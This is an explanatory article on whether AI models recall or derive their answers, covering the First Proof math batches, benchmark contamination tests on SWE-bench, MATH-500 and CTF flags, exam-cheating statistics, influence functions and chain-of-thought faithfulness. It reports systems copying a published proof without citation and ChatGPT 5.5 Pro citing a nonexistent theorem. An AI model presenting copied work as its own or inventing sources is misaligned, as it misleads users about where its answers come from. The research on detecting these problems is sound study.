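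Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. ProofCouncil passed on six, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on five each, and Momus on one, though its team reported technical faults during the run. Other strong models had already failed all ten in the 30-minute trials, so these problems are probably harder than a random selection of problems with short proofs.

### A problem with a near neighbour

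Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University. If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends, you get a Möbius band. Schwartz had recently proved that a strip one unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long to make a smooth band that doesn't pass through itself, which solved a problem that had been open for almost 50 years. His new problem replaces paper, which can't stretch, with a band of flat triangles. Each triangle's edge along the side of the band gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is the limit here too.

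Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

Three systems passed, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line, with the same terms, such as "T-patterns" and "bends", and the same labels, B, T, D and H, but did not cite the paper. The UCLA harness also kept the labels, and cited two much older authors but not Schwartz. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him only as background for a different part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a person had submitted it.

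Someone who found the proof independently would be very unlikely to choose all the same labels, so the matching labels are much better evidence of copying than the proof's correctness. But we can't tell from the labels whether the systems remembered Schwartz's proof from training or read it during the test, when they could download some papers.

Momus used the same paper differently. It applied Schwartz's theorem directly, although the theorem does not cover bands that stretch, and the referees rejected its solution. The three systems that passed had to notice that the method would still work and adapt each step to triangles. They also had to show that bands only slightly longer than √3 are possible, which ProofCouncil did with a six-triangle construction that surprised the referees. ProofCouncil's solution seems to combine procedure recall with some derivation of its own.

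### Proofs unlike the human ones

For three other problems, systems found arguments that differed from those of the contributors. In Problem 3, several non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is kept with probability p, independently of the others. The task is to find the values of p for which the total of the kept weights is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. If p is 0.4 and there are three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only when at least two are kept. This happens with probability 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so 0.4 is not one of these values.

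The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had connected the problem to a famous conjecture about sums of numbers, which let them prove that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works. ProofCouncil missed this connection but proved that p works when it is 1 divided by a whole number, which was already known, and when it is 2 divided by a whole number of at least 6, which appears to be new. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Its answer was partial, as the human one was, but all three referees passed it.

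Problem 5 is to determine whether an equation for a curve that is constantly shaken at random, and pushed whenever it crosses zero, allows more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that it doesn't. They had written that the push was too irregular for several classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an added push. ProofCouncil proved a new estimate to control the push, and then used Girsanov's theorem after all. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the corresponding result in the human proof.

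Problem 9 asked for a way to interpret certain coefficients in algebra as counts of objects. Three systems gave correct interpretations that differed from each other and from the contributors', so they can't all have been repeating one stored answer. But at least one, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, clearly relied on a contributor's published work in part of its proof without citing it there.

These solutions are better evidence of derivation than the ones for Problem 2, but a proof that differs from the contributor's may still resemble somebody else's, and nobody can compare it with everything in a model's training data. The referees recognized Schwartz's proof because they knew it well, and one of them seems to have been Schwartz himself. On Problem 1, referees thought that two of the systems had probably been inspired by papers by the logician Dan Turetsky, but they could not be sure.

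Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best when a problem was similar in structure to results in the literature. Problem 7, which used a newly defined geometric object, was one of the exceptions. All four systems showed that the object did not always have a certain property. The problem's contributor had warned that most of the difficulty lay in understanding the definition, and had found a counterexample after a few hours. A new problem can be easy, which is another reason to look at what a solution required as well as whether the problem was new.

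A system can also appear to remember something that does not exist. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few steps. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the one quoted was essentially the statement the system had been asked to prove.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) discuss the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that earlier literature contaminates problems to different degrees. At one extreme, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques, as mathematicians also do in work they can publish as research. The solutions to Problem 2 lie somewhere in between, and the solution to Problem 5 is much closer to ordinary research.

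### The third batch

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch on October 14. This time the problems had proofs of up to 12 pages, and a wrong answer could lose points. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) identifies the models used by the other three systems. MerLean, which also used OpenAI models, solved four problems. Siege, which used Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to submit an answer to five. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

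OpenAI's model solved five of ten problems in June and seven of ten in October, but ten problems are too few to be sure it improved. A system with a steady 60% chance of solving each problem would solve five or fewer in 37% of batches and seven or more in 38%. Even nine out of ten is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The two batches also contained different problems, and nobody knows whether they were equally hard.

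Citations improved but were still a weakness. The referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Poor citations make it harder to tell which ideas came from the literature. Three of the five systems could search the web, so they may have found some of those ideas during the test.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes another system, Ansatz, which attempted the same ten problems without access to the web. It used GPT-6 Astra and solved eight within a time limit and a ninth after its developers lifted the limit, so web search does not seem essential. A language model rather than a panel of experts compared its results with the published answers, so we can be less confident that the proofs are correct.

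Ansatz had also attempted the second batch in September, using GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine problems completely and part of the tenth. In June, no system had received a passing grade on more than six. The newer model and the harness may account for the improvement, but the human solutions had been public since June 10, and turning off web access does not remove what a model read in training. Unless GPT-5.6 Sol's training text ended before June 10, its success can't count as evidence about unseen problems.

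Publishing the questions and answers lets everyone check the grading, but then the questions can't be reused. First Proof therefore needs new problems for each batch and plans a fourth for January 2027. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025. They also held back some extra questions in case the set leaked when they sent it to companies' models.

Problems that nobody has solved avoid some of these difficulties, because there is no solution to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem and required proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other models solved none. These low scores don't show that the models rely on recall when they succeed elsewhere, because the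 problems had also defeated mathematicians, and even someone who derives every answer would fail if the problems were hard enough.

### Questions dated after training

Finding unpublished problems takes a lot of work, so many researchers use recent ones. Abouzaid and colleagues describe a benchmark called RealMath, which collects theorems from papers posted after a model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) mentions two others, LemmaBench and ArXivMath, that also use recent papers to reduce the risk of contamination.

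If a model's training text ends in March, it can't include a paper that first appeared in June. But the author may have presented the paper's theorem in a talk the year before, or proved a similar one in an earlier paper. Developers may also continue to train a model on newer text after the cutoff they announce. A publication date after the cutoff is good evidence that the model was not trained on a particular document, but weaker evidence that the idea was absent from its training text.

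Nobody can remember something that has not happened yet, so forecasting questions rule out recall, but it can take months or years to find out whether a forecast was right. To save time, researchers often ask models to "predict" past events as if they were still in the future, which is called backtesting. This works well for a simple formula, which uses only the data it is given, but a language model may have already read about the outcome.

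Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall the exact values of many economic indicators from before their training cutoffs. Telling the models to ignore what they knew from after a given date did not solve the problem. Hiding names and dates did not solve it either, because the models were good at identifying the company a text was about from a few clues.

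A successful backtest is hard to interpret. Suppose a skilled forecaster can predict whether the stock market will rise or fall 55% of the time, and someone who remembers what happened is right 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of skill to recall for a correct answer is then 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58, so each success makes recall more likely, and a long run of them would be a reason for suspicion.

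Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe less obvious ways for information about the future to leak into a test. One is to use only questions that have already been settled. If such a set includes the question of whether someone will walk on Mars before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be settled until 2040. Another is to let a model search for old news. Even if the search engine returns only pages dated before a cutoff, some of those pages may have been updated since, and later events may influence which ones it ranks highest.

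The safest approach is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Even then, a correct forecast may come from a simple rule, such as predicting that things will stay the same, so researchers need to compare the model's forecasts with those from such rules.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen year. Everything that happened after that year is new to the model, and researchers can check its predictions without waiting.

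Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) did this for materials science in *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature*. Their program, much simpler than a modern language model, read summaries of scientific papers and represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers. The word "thermoelectric" describes materials that turn heat into electricity. The researchers looked for materials whose numbers were close to that word's but which no paper in the collection had studied for that purpose.

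They repeated this with collections that ended in different years. On average, the program's top 50 candidates were eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. This can't have been recall, because the studies did not exist yet. But the program only ranked the materials and could not explain why one might work or test whether it did. Its rankings may also have partly predicted what scientists would find interesting, which is easier than predicting which materials are good thermoelectrics.

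He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a series of language models, each with a later cutoff date for its training text, and used them to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news. The models did about as well as a much larger model that had read later text, so knowledge of the future seems to have given little advantage in this task. This is compatible with the findings of Lopez-Lira and colleagues, because a model is more likely to remember a famous economic statistic than how one company's shares moved on one day.

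Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test: train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be impressive evidence of derivation, but the test would be difficult to run fairly. Scanned copies of old books may contain later prefaces and notes, and there is far less text from before 1911 than modern models usually learn from. The examiners also know the answer, so their questions could give it away or point the model to the right problem, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which problem was worth years of work.

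### Facts that nobody has connected

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson reached a new idea by combining published facts. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, he cited medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white, often have unusually viscous blood. He suggested that fish oil might help these patients. Swanson had read both facts but found no paper that connected them, so he could not have remembered the conclusion.

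Researchers use the same structure to test language models. A two-hop question requires two facts that share a middle term. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actor Scarlett Johansson was born?" She was born in 1984, and the 1984 games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But a model could get this right without using either fact, because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together.

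Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude such shortcuts by removing questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions whose answers a model could easily guess. They then tested whether a model that knew both facts separately could combine them without writing down any steps.

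The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the middle term was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. They did much better when they could write out the steps. The 80% is good evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, because they had probably never seen the answers connected with the questions. The 5% shows that a failure can be misleading, because the models knew both facts and could often combine them in writing.

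Nobody can be certain what a commercial model was trained on. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own small models on invented facts. For example, the facts "Ann's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's home town is Oslo" can be combined into the two-hop question "Where does Ann's teacher come from?" The researchers divided the facts into two groups and taught the models all of them, but made two-hop training questions from only the first group. They then tested the models on new combinations of facts from both groups.

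| First fact appeared in two-hop training? | Second fact appeared in two-hop training? | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

At first, the model only memorized the combinations it had trained on. With more training, it began to solve new ones, as long as its training had included the second fact in some other combination. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed even though it could state both facts correctly.

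Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the model processes a question layer by layer. When it learned "Ben's home town is Oslo" as a single fact, its early layers found the answer and its later layers only had to output it. In a two-hop question, the early layers are used to find Ben, so the later layers have to find Oslo, which they never learned to do for that fact. The researchers then built a version that runs the question through the same layers twice, so whatever it learns for the first step is also available for the second. This version solved all four kinds of new combination.

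The original model had learned the same facts, but it failed on half of the combinations because of how it was built. It could still work out answers it had never seen when it had been trained to use the second fact in that position.

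## Looking for traces of earlier exposure

An examiner who wants to know whether somebody had already seen the questions on last year's exam needs signs of that exposure, because new questions can't show it. Testing organizations have long looked for such signs in people's answers, and researchers now use similar methods on language models.

### Answers that come too quickly

Someone who has seen a hard question and its solution can usually answer it faster than someone who has to work it out. But some people are quick at everything, and some questions take nobody long. Statisticians therefore use the rest of the exam to estimate how long a particular person should need for a particular question. A common model is

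log T = b − s + e

Here T is the time the person takes, b is the time the question usually takes, s is the person's speed, and e is random variation. Suppose the average candidate needs 120 seconds for a question, and one candidate has worked twice as fast as average on everything else. We would expect her to need about 60 seconds. If she answers in 8 seconds, she may have already known the question if she is right, but she probably guessed if she is wrong.

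Qian, Staniewska and colleagues applied this idea to two professional licensing exams in *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* (2016). They estimated the usual response times from early candidates, then looked for unexpectedly fast correct answers from later candidates, who might have heard about the questions. They found 2 suspicious questions out of 111 and 2 suspicious candidates out of 1,172 in one exam, and none in the other. This is encouraging, though a candidate who knows about the method could evade it by waiting a minute before answering.

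Response times are more informative when the examiner also changes the question. *Upon Repeated Reflection* describes an experiment with people who take many paid online surveys, where the bat-and-ball puzzle is common. One version asked for the price of the bat instead of the ball, so the right answer was $1.05. People who gave a price for the ball, apparently remembering an answer to the familiar question, answered much faster than those who gave one for the bat.

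Even a good detection method can flag mostly innocent people. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes one that updates the odds of cheating after each answer. In a test of 28 questions, 15 of them leaked, it caught 80% of the people who had seen the leaked questions and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.03, or about 27. But if only 1 in 100 candidates has seen the questions, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to about 27:99, which is a probability of 21%, so almost four out of five flagged candidates would be innocent.

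### Why a shared mistake is stronger evidence

Suppose two students sitting next to each other both answer a multiple-choice question correctly. If 80% of students get the question right, a student working alone would match a neighbour's correct answer 80% of the time, while a student who copies would match it nearly every time. The likelihood ratio of copying to independent work is about 1/0.80, or 1.25, so the match is very weak evidence of copying.

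Now suppose both chose the same wrong option. If the 20% of students who get the question wrong split evenly among four wrong options, a student working alone would choose this one 5% of the time. The ratio is now 1/0.05, or 20, so this one shared mistake provides more evidence than 13 shared correct answers.

Two people who have never met may give the same answer because it is correct. If the answer is wrong, they have a reason to agree only if the mistake is a natural one to make. For example, two people who both answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle have probably just made the same slip. Two students who make the same error may also have learned it from the same teacher.

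Some methods use only correct answers. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* analysed 7,403 exams at the University of Porto by comparing the number of correct answers each pair of students shared with the number their scores would predict. Two students who each get 80 of 100 equally difficult questions right should share about 64 correct answers by chance. A course with 247 students has 30,381 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would flag about 30 innocent pairs. The researchers therefore used a stricter threshold.

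Like a mistake, any arbitrary detail can be a sign of earlier exposure, as the matching labels were in First Proof's Problem 2. Most tests for earlier exposure in language models also look for details that a model could not easily work out.

### Completing a question from its first half

In a completion test, researchers give a model the beginning of a published question and check whether it continues with the original words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B continued exactly as in the original, asking whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a similarly sized model from Meta, produced a different question, about divisors.

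The researchers repeated this with six sets of problems. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of each one.

| Test set | Number of questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
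| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model had evidently seen many of the older questions. It completed half of MATH-500 but none of the 2025 questions, and if it were just good at predicting how mathematicians write, it should have completed some of those too. Minerva Math is an exception among the older sets. The model could complete hardly any of it, even though it was public well before the model, so publication does not guarantee that a model can recite a question.

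A model can sometimes guess the missing part of a question when that part is short, because many competition problems end in similar ways, for example by asking for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. When the researchers left out only the last fifth of each question, the Qwen model completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 and Llama completed 10%. The comparison with new questions shows how often models guess the ending correctly.

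Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen model answered 53.6% correctly and Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, they scored 2% and 1%. On MATH-500, the Qwen model often wrote out the rest of the question first, followed by a coherent solution. In those cases it had clearly recalled the question, but it might have worked out the answer rather than memorized it.

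### When random rewards seemed to work

Wu and colleagues ran these tests to explain a strange result in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded attempts. Normally the reward is for a correct answer. Other researchers had found that Qwen models also improved on standard mathematics tests when the rewards were random, while Llama models improved little or not at all.

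Random rewards might have helped the Qwen models retrieve answers they had memorized, or the models might have been so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. To decide between these explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that combined whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes in up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps. The model improved steadily when they rewarded accurate answers, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they rewarded wrong answers, its performance collapsed.

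They also propose a mechanism. The training algorithm limits each update, so that a token's probability should stay between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. Within these limits, random rewards mostly cancel out. Beyond them, random rewards tend to push the probability up if it has fallen too far and down if it has risen too far. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't pass its upper limit, which is 1.02, so on balance random rewards can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can pass either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so the pushes balance. Tokens in a memorized answer usually have high probabilities, so random rewards would strengthen them.

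The completion tests leave little doubt that the Qwen models had seen MATH-500. The training experiment is weaker evidence that memorized answers caused the improvement. It compared MATH-500 with long decimal calculations, which are quite unlike competition problems, and the researchers gave partial rewards for nearly right answers only on the calculations. The proposed mechanism would also strengthen any answer the model was already confident of, including one it had derived. Without the prompt's format, the model had scored about as well before training as it did afterward, so much of the apparent improvement came from getting used to that format.

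Still, the study shows that contamination can mislead researchers about how models learn to reason, as well as about their scores. Several groups had based their conclusions about such learning on tests whose questions the models could recite.

### Answering without the necessary information

In a missing-information test, researchers ask a model for something that nobody could work out from the information provided. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one in *Reveree* to study reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. People practise this in "capture the flag" challenges by analysing a program to find a secret string called the flag. The researchers gave models the description of each challenge but not the program, and asked for the flag.

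Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flags for two of the 27 challenges (7.4%) from picoCTF, a popular series for students. This is hard to explain except by memory. If a flag contained just eight random hexadecimal digits, a guess would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The models gave no exact flags for the 61 challenges in another collection, NYU-CTF.

Benkraouda and colleagues also counted partial matches, in which the model's reply shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. The partial-match rate on picoCTF was 25.9% for both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Partial matches are weaker evidence of earlier exposure, because flags often contain ordinary words related to the challenge, which a model may guess.

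Reddy M and Karmakar tried a similar test on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. Knowledge of the subject can help a model work out the right answer, but it is much less help in producing a particular wrong one. The six models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time on average, and Qwen3-235B had the highest rate, at 21.4%.

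The researchers estimated that guessing would succeed about 0% of the time, which is too low. If the other options are "2", "4" and "8", "16" is a reasonable guess. If they are "I only", "II only" and "both", the fourth is probably "neither". The same test on newly written questions would have shown how often guessing works.

They also report that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization, but this figure depends on looser criteria. It includes questions for which a model got half the words of the hidden option, and those for which it filled in one missing word in the question, which any fluent reader can often do. DeepSeek-R1's results are also suspicious. The model never restored an option exactly but supposedly got half the words 76.6% of the time, perhaps because the scoring program read its working instead of its final reply. Without DeepSeek-R1, the average rate of exact restoration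 is 17%.

When the same researchers searched the web for these questions, they found both substantial overlap and the correct answer for only 13.8% of them. The gap between 13.8% and 72.5% is a good reason to check what "contamination rates" measure before comparing them.

### Finding the faulty file

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, has become the most closely examined case. In each task, a model receives a report of a problem in one of 12 open-source projects, along with the project's code, and has to write a fix. The fix succeeds if it passes tests that the model can't see.

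In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the report and the project's name, and asked which file contained the fault. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file 76% of the time. It was still right 70% of the time when the researchers left out reports containing file paths or import statements, which could give the answer away.

A model may guess the file because it knows how programmers usually organize projects, or because it knows this project well. The researchers therefore ran the same test on seven other popular projects, where the best models named a correct file only a little more than half the time. All ten models also did worse on more recent reports from the original 12 projects. This second comparison is more useful because the projects stay the same, though their files may have changed since the models were trained.

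Liang and colleagues then showed models the code just before each part the original programmers had changed, and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one part of the fix exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest rate. Some of these parts may be only a line or two long and easy to guess. Without a similar test on new code, we can't tell how many matches came from memory.

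OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which researchers had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered about a task. GPT-5 was given the task and its solution, and another model checked that it had not given away too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix.

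These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how often memory helped in an ordinary test, because an interrogator that adapts its questions is designed to find the worst cases. GPT-5.2's work on 31 tasks comes closer to showing this. It solved them even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible, since the hidden tests demanded things that the task descriptions left out. One task needed a new parameter named `edit_only`. In its chain of thought, the model mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

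Nobody could derive that name from the description, so the model used something it had learned earlier. It may have read the project's public release notes, as a programmer might, without having seen the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination and partly because many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

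If researchers have a model's training data, they can search it for the question. They can also ask how much a particular document contributed to a particular answer, which is more useful. To measure this directly, they would remove the document, retrain the model, and see how much less likely the answer became. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with a method called influence functions.

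The estimate starts from the fact that each training document pushes the model's weights in some direction. A small change in the weights also makes any given answer more or less likely. If a document pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely, it has a positive influence on that answer. In symbols,

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L describes how changing each weight would affect the model's error on the document, and ∇f describes how it would affect the log-probability of the answer. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. H⁻¹ corrects for the rest of the training data, which constrains some weights more than others.

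Suppose a model has only two weights and we can ignore this correction. If a document pushes the weights by 2 and 1, and the answer's log-probability rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first weight and doesn't depend on the second, the influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. A document that pushes them by −1 and 4 has an influence of −3, which means it made the answer less likely. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers also have to approximate H.

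Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced each model's replies to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question asked for the height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving an equation for x. The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents.

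| Model | Answer found for factual questions (%) | Answer found for reasoning questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35 billion weights | 30 | 0 |

For the reasoning questions, they counted an answer as present even if its steps were spread over several documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they checked, such steps appeared in the 5 million documents, but not in the most influential ones.

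The influential documents often explained how to solve that kind of problem. For slopes, they included the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and programs that calculate it. Such documents were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers differed. This mostly did not happen with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so similar wording does not seem to explain this pattern.

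Ruis and colleagues say the models learned "procedural knowledge" from these documents, meaning knowledge of how to do something. In the terms used here, this is evidence for procedure recall. The models already knew what a slope is and used that knowledge to work out the slope of a particular line, rather than looking up the answer.

The results are less conclusive about any single answer. Even for factual questions, which require memory, the researchers did not find the answer in the most influential documents for 45% of questions with the smaller model and 70% with the larger one. This is partly because they deliberately included factual questions that the models got wrong. Still, failing to find an answer in the influential documents is only weak evidence that a model did not recall it.

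The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so it may have missed more influential ones. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that such simple arithmetic depends on rare documents, which seems reasonable. They checked the method by removing documents with high estimated influence from a smaller set of training data and retraining a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. Their conclusions cover only easy mathematics, where methods are common in the training data. Ruis and colleagues also note that models can retrieve solutions they have seen often enough.

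### Exposure that leaves no trace

Searches of training data usually look for runs of identical words. Reddy M and Karmakar, for instance, compared sequences of eight words. Such a search would find a copy of "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?", but would miss "Add up the first hundred positive integers" or the same question in Spanish. Someone who had read either of these versions could still remember the answer, 5050. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which such searches missed reworded test questions that still affected models' scores. They also found that documents containing the answers to factual questions were often in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese.

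Completion tests have the same weakness, because a model that learned a solution from a forum discussion may know the answer without being able to recite the official question. So the Qwen model's failure to complete Minerva Math showed only that it had not memorized the wording. If a set was published after the model was trained, the publication date is better evidence than a failed completion that the model had not seen the problems.

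*The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* describes an experiment that gave some people advance knowledge of an exam to find out which statistics would detect it. It notes that real advance knowledge can range from unreliable notes about old questions to an exact copy of the exam. A method that catches people with the exact copy may miss those with only the notes.

### Exposure without use

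A positive result shows that someone could have recalled the answer, but they may still have worked it out. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* raises this difficulty for medical exams, where students who have seen a question in advance may have forgotten it or may know the subject well enough not to need it.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both exposure and its effect for four models on SWE-bench Verified. To measure exposure, human experts revealed each task's description a little at a time and checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet been given. Every model did so for more than 65% of the tasks, and every model recalled specific parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%.

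They then disguised the tasks without changing what the programs did. They reworded the descriptions, reordered functions, rewrote some of the code, and renamed things throughout, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The share of tasks the models solved fell by 6 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

The drop on the old tasks is more likely due to the models' familiarity with them than to disguised code being harder to work with. When Chen and colleagues disguised tasks created after the models' release, the models solved about as many as before, although they needed more steps. The drop is much smaller than the share of tasks that the models had apparently seen.

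The share of tasks on which models used memory could be higher or lower than 6% to 14%. A model that remembers the idea behind a fix can still apply it after all the names have changed, so the drop may not capture every use of memory. But some of the drop may come from losing general familiarity with a well-known project, which programmers also benefit from, rather than from losing memories of particular fixes.

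Benkraouda and colleagues renamed the reverse-engineering challenges that each model had already solved. On picoCTF, where the models could recall some flags, renaming lowered their scores by at most 5 percentage points. On NYU-CTF, where they could recall almost none, it lowered them by between 7.7 and 30 points. Chance may explain some of these drops, especially on the harder NYU-CTF challenges, because the models had only one attempt at each. But the results don't support the assumption that a model relies most on memory where it shows the clearest traces of exposure.

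Even a perfect measurement of how much exposure helps would not show how often a model recalls its answers. Suppose a model solves 80% of questions it has never seen and 90% of equally difficult questions it has seen. Exposure adds 10 points, so about one in nine of its correct answers to the familiar questions depends on having seen them. It could have solved the other eight without having seen them, but it may still have recalled those answers.

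## What written reasoning shows

Even if we know that a model has seen a question, we still don't know how it reached a particular answer. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so we can read it, as a teacher who doubted a pupil's answer would read the working.

### The case for reading the working

In one puzzle, you start with a whole number, halve it if it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. You repeat this until you reach 1, and the answer is the number of steps. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps (13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), but starting from 27 takes 111. If someone answers only "111", we can't tell whether they went through the steps, but if they write out all the numbers, we can check each one.

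Writing out the steps also helps the person doing the calculation, because each number determines what to do next and there is no easy way to know in advance when the sequence will end. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a language model generally can't do this sort of search without writing anything down. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which is enough for a fixed series of operations, such as working out n(n + 1)/2, but not for a calculation that could take 10 steps or 111. If it writes down each result, it can read it back and continue for as long as the problem requires. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an idealized model can carry out any computation of t steps if it can write t tokens first.

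When a problem is long enough, the model has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, so it probably relies on the written steps. How long the problem must be depends on the model. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing detailed steps. The absence of written steps is also poor evidence that a model didn't reason. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of Stephen Hawking, who could still reason after he lost his speech, although other people could no longer follow his reasoning directly.

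Written working is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. An examiner can often check validity mechanically, by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof through a computer. One suggested test of faithfulness is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes too.

Suppose we edit a model's working for 27 so that the first result is 84 instead of 82. The sequence then continues 42, 21, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so a model that relies on its working should answer 10. If it still answers 111, it may have remembered the answer, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

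### Answers available before the working

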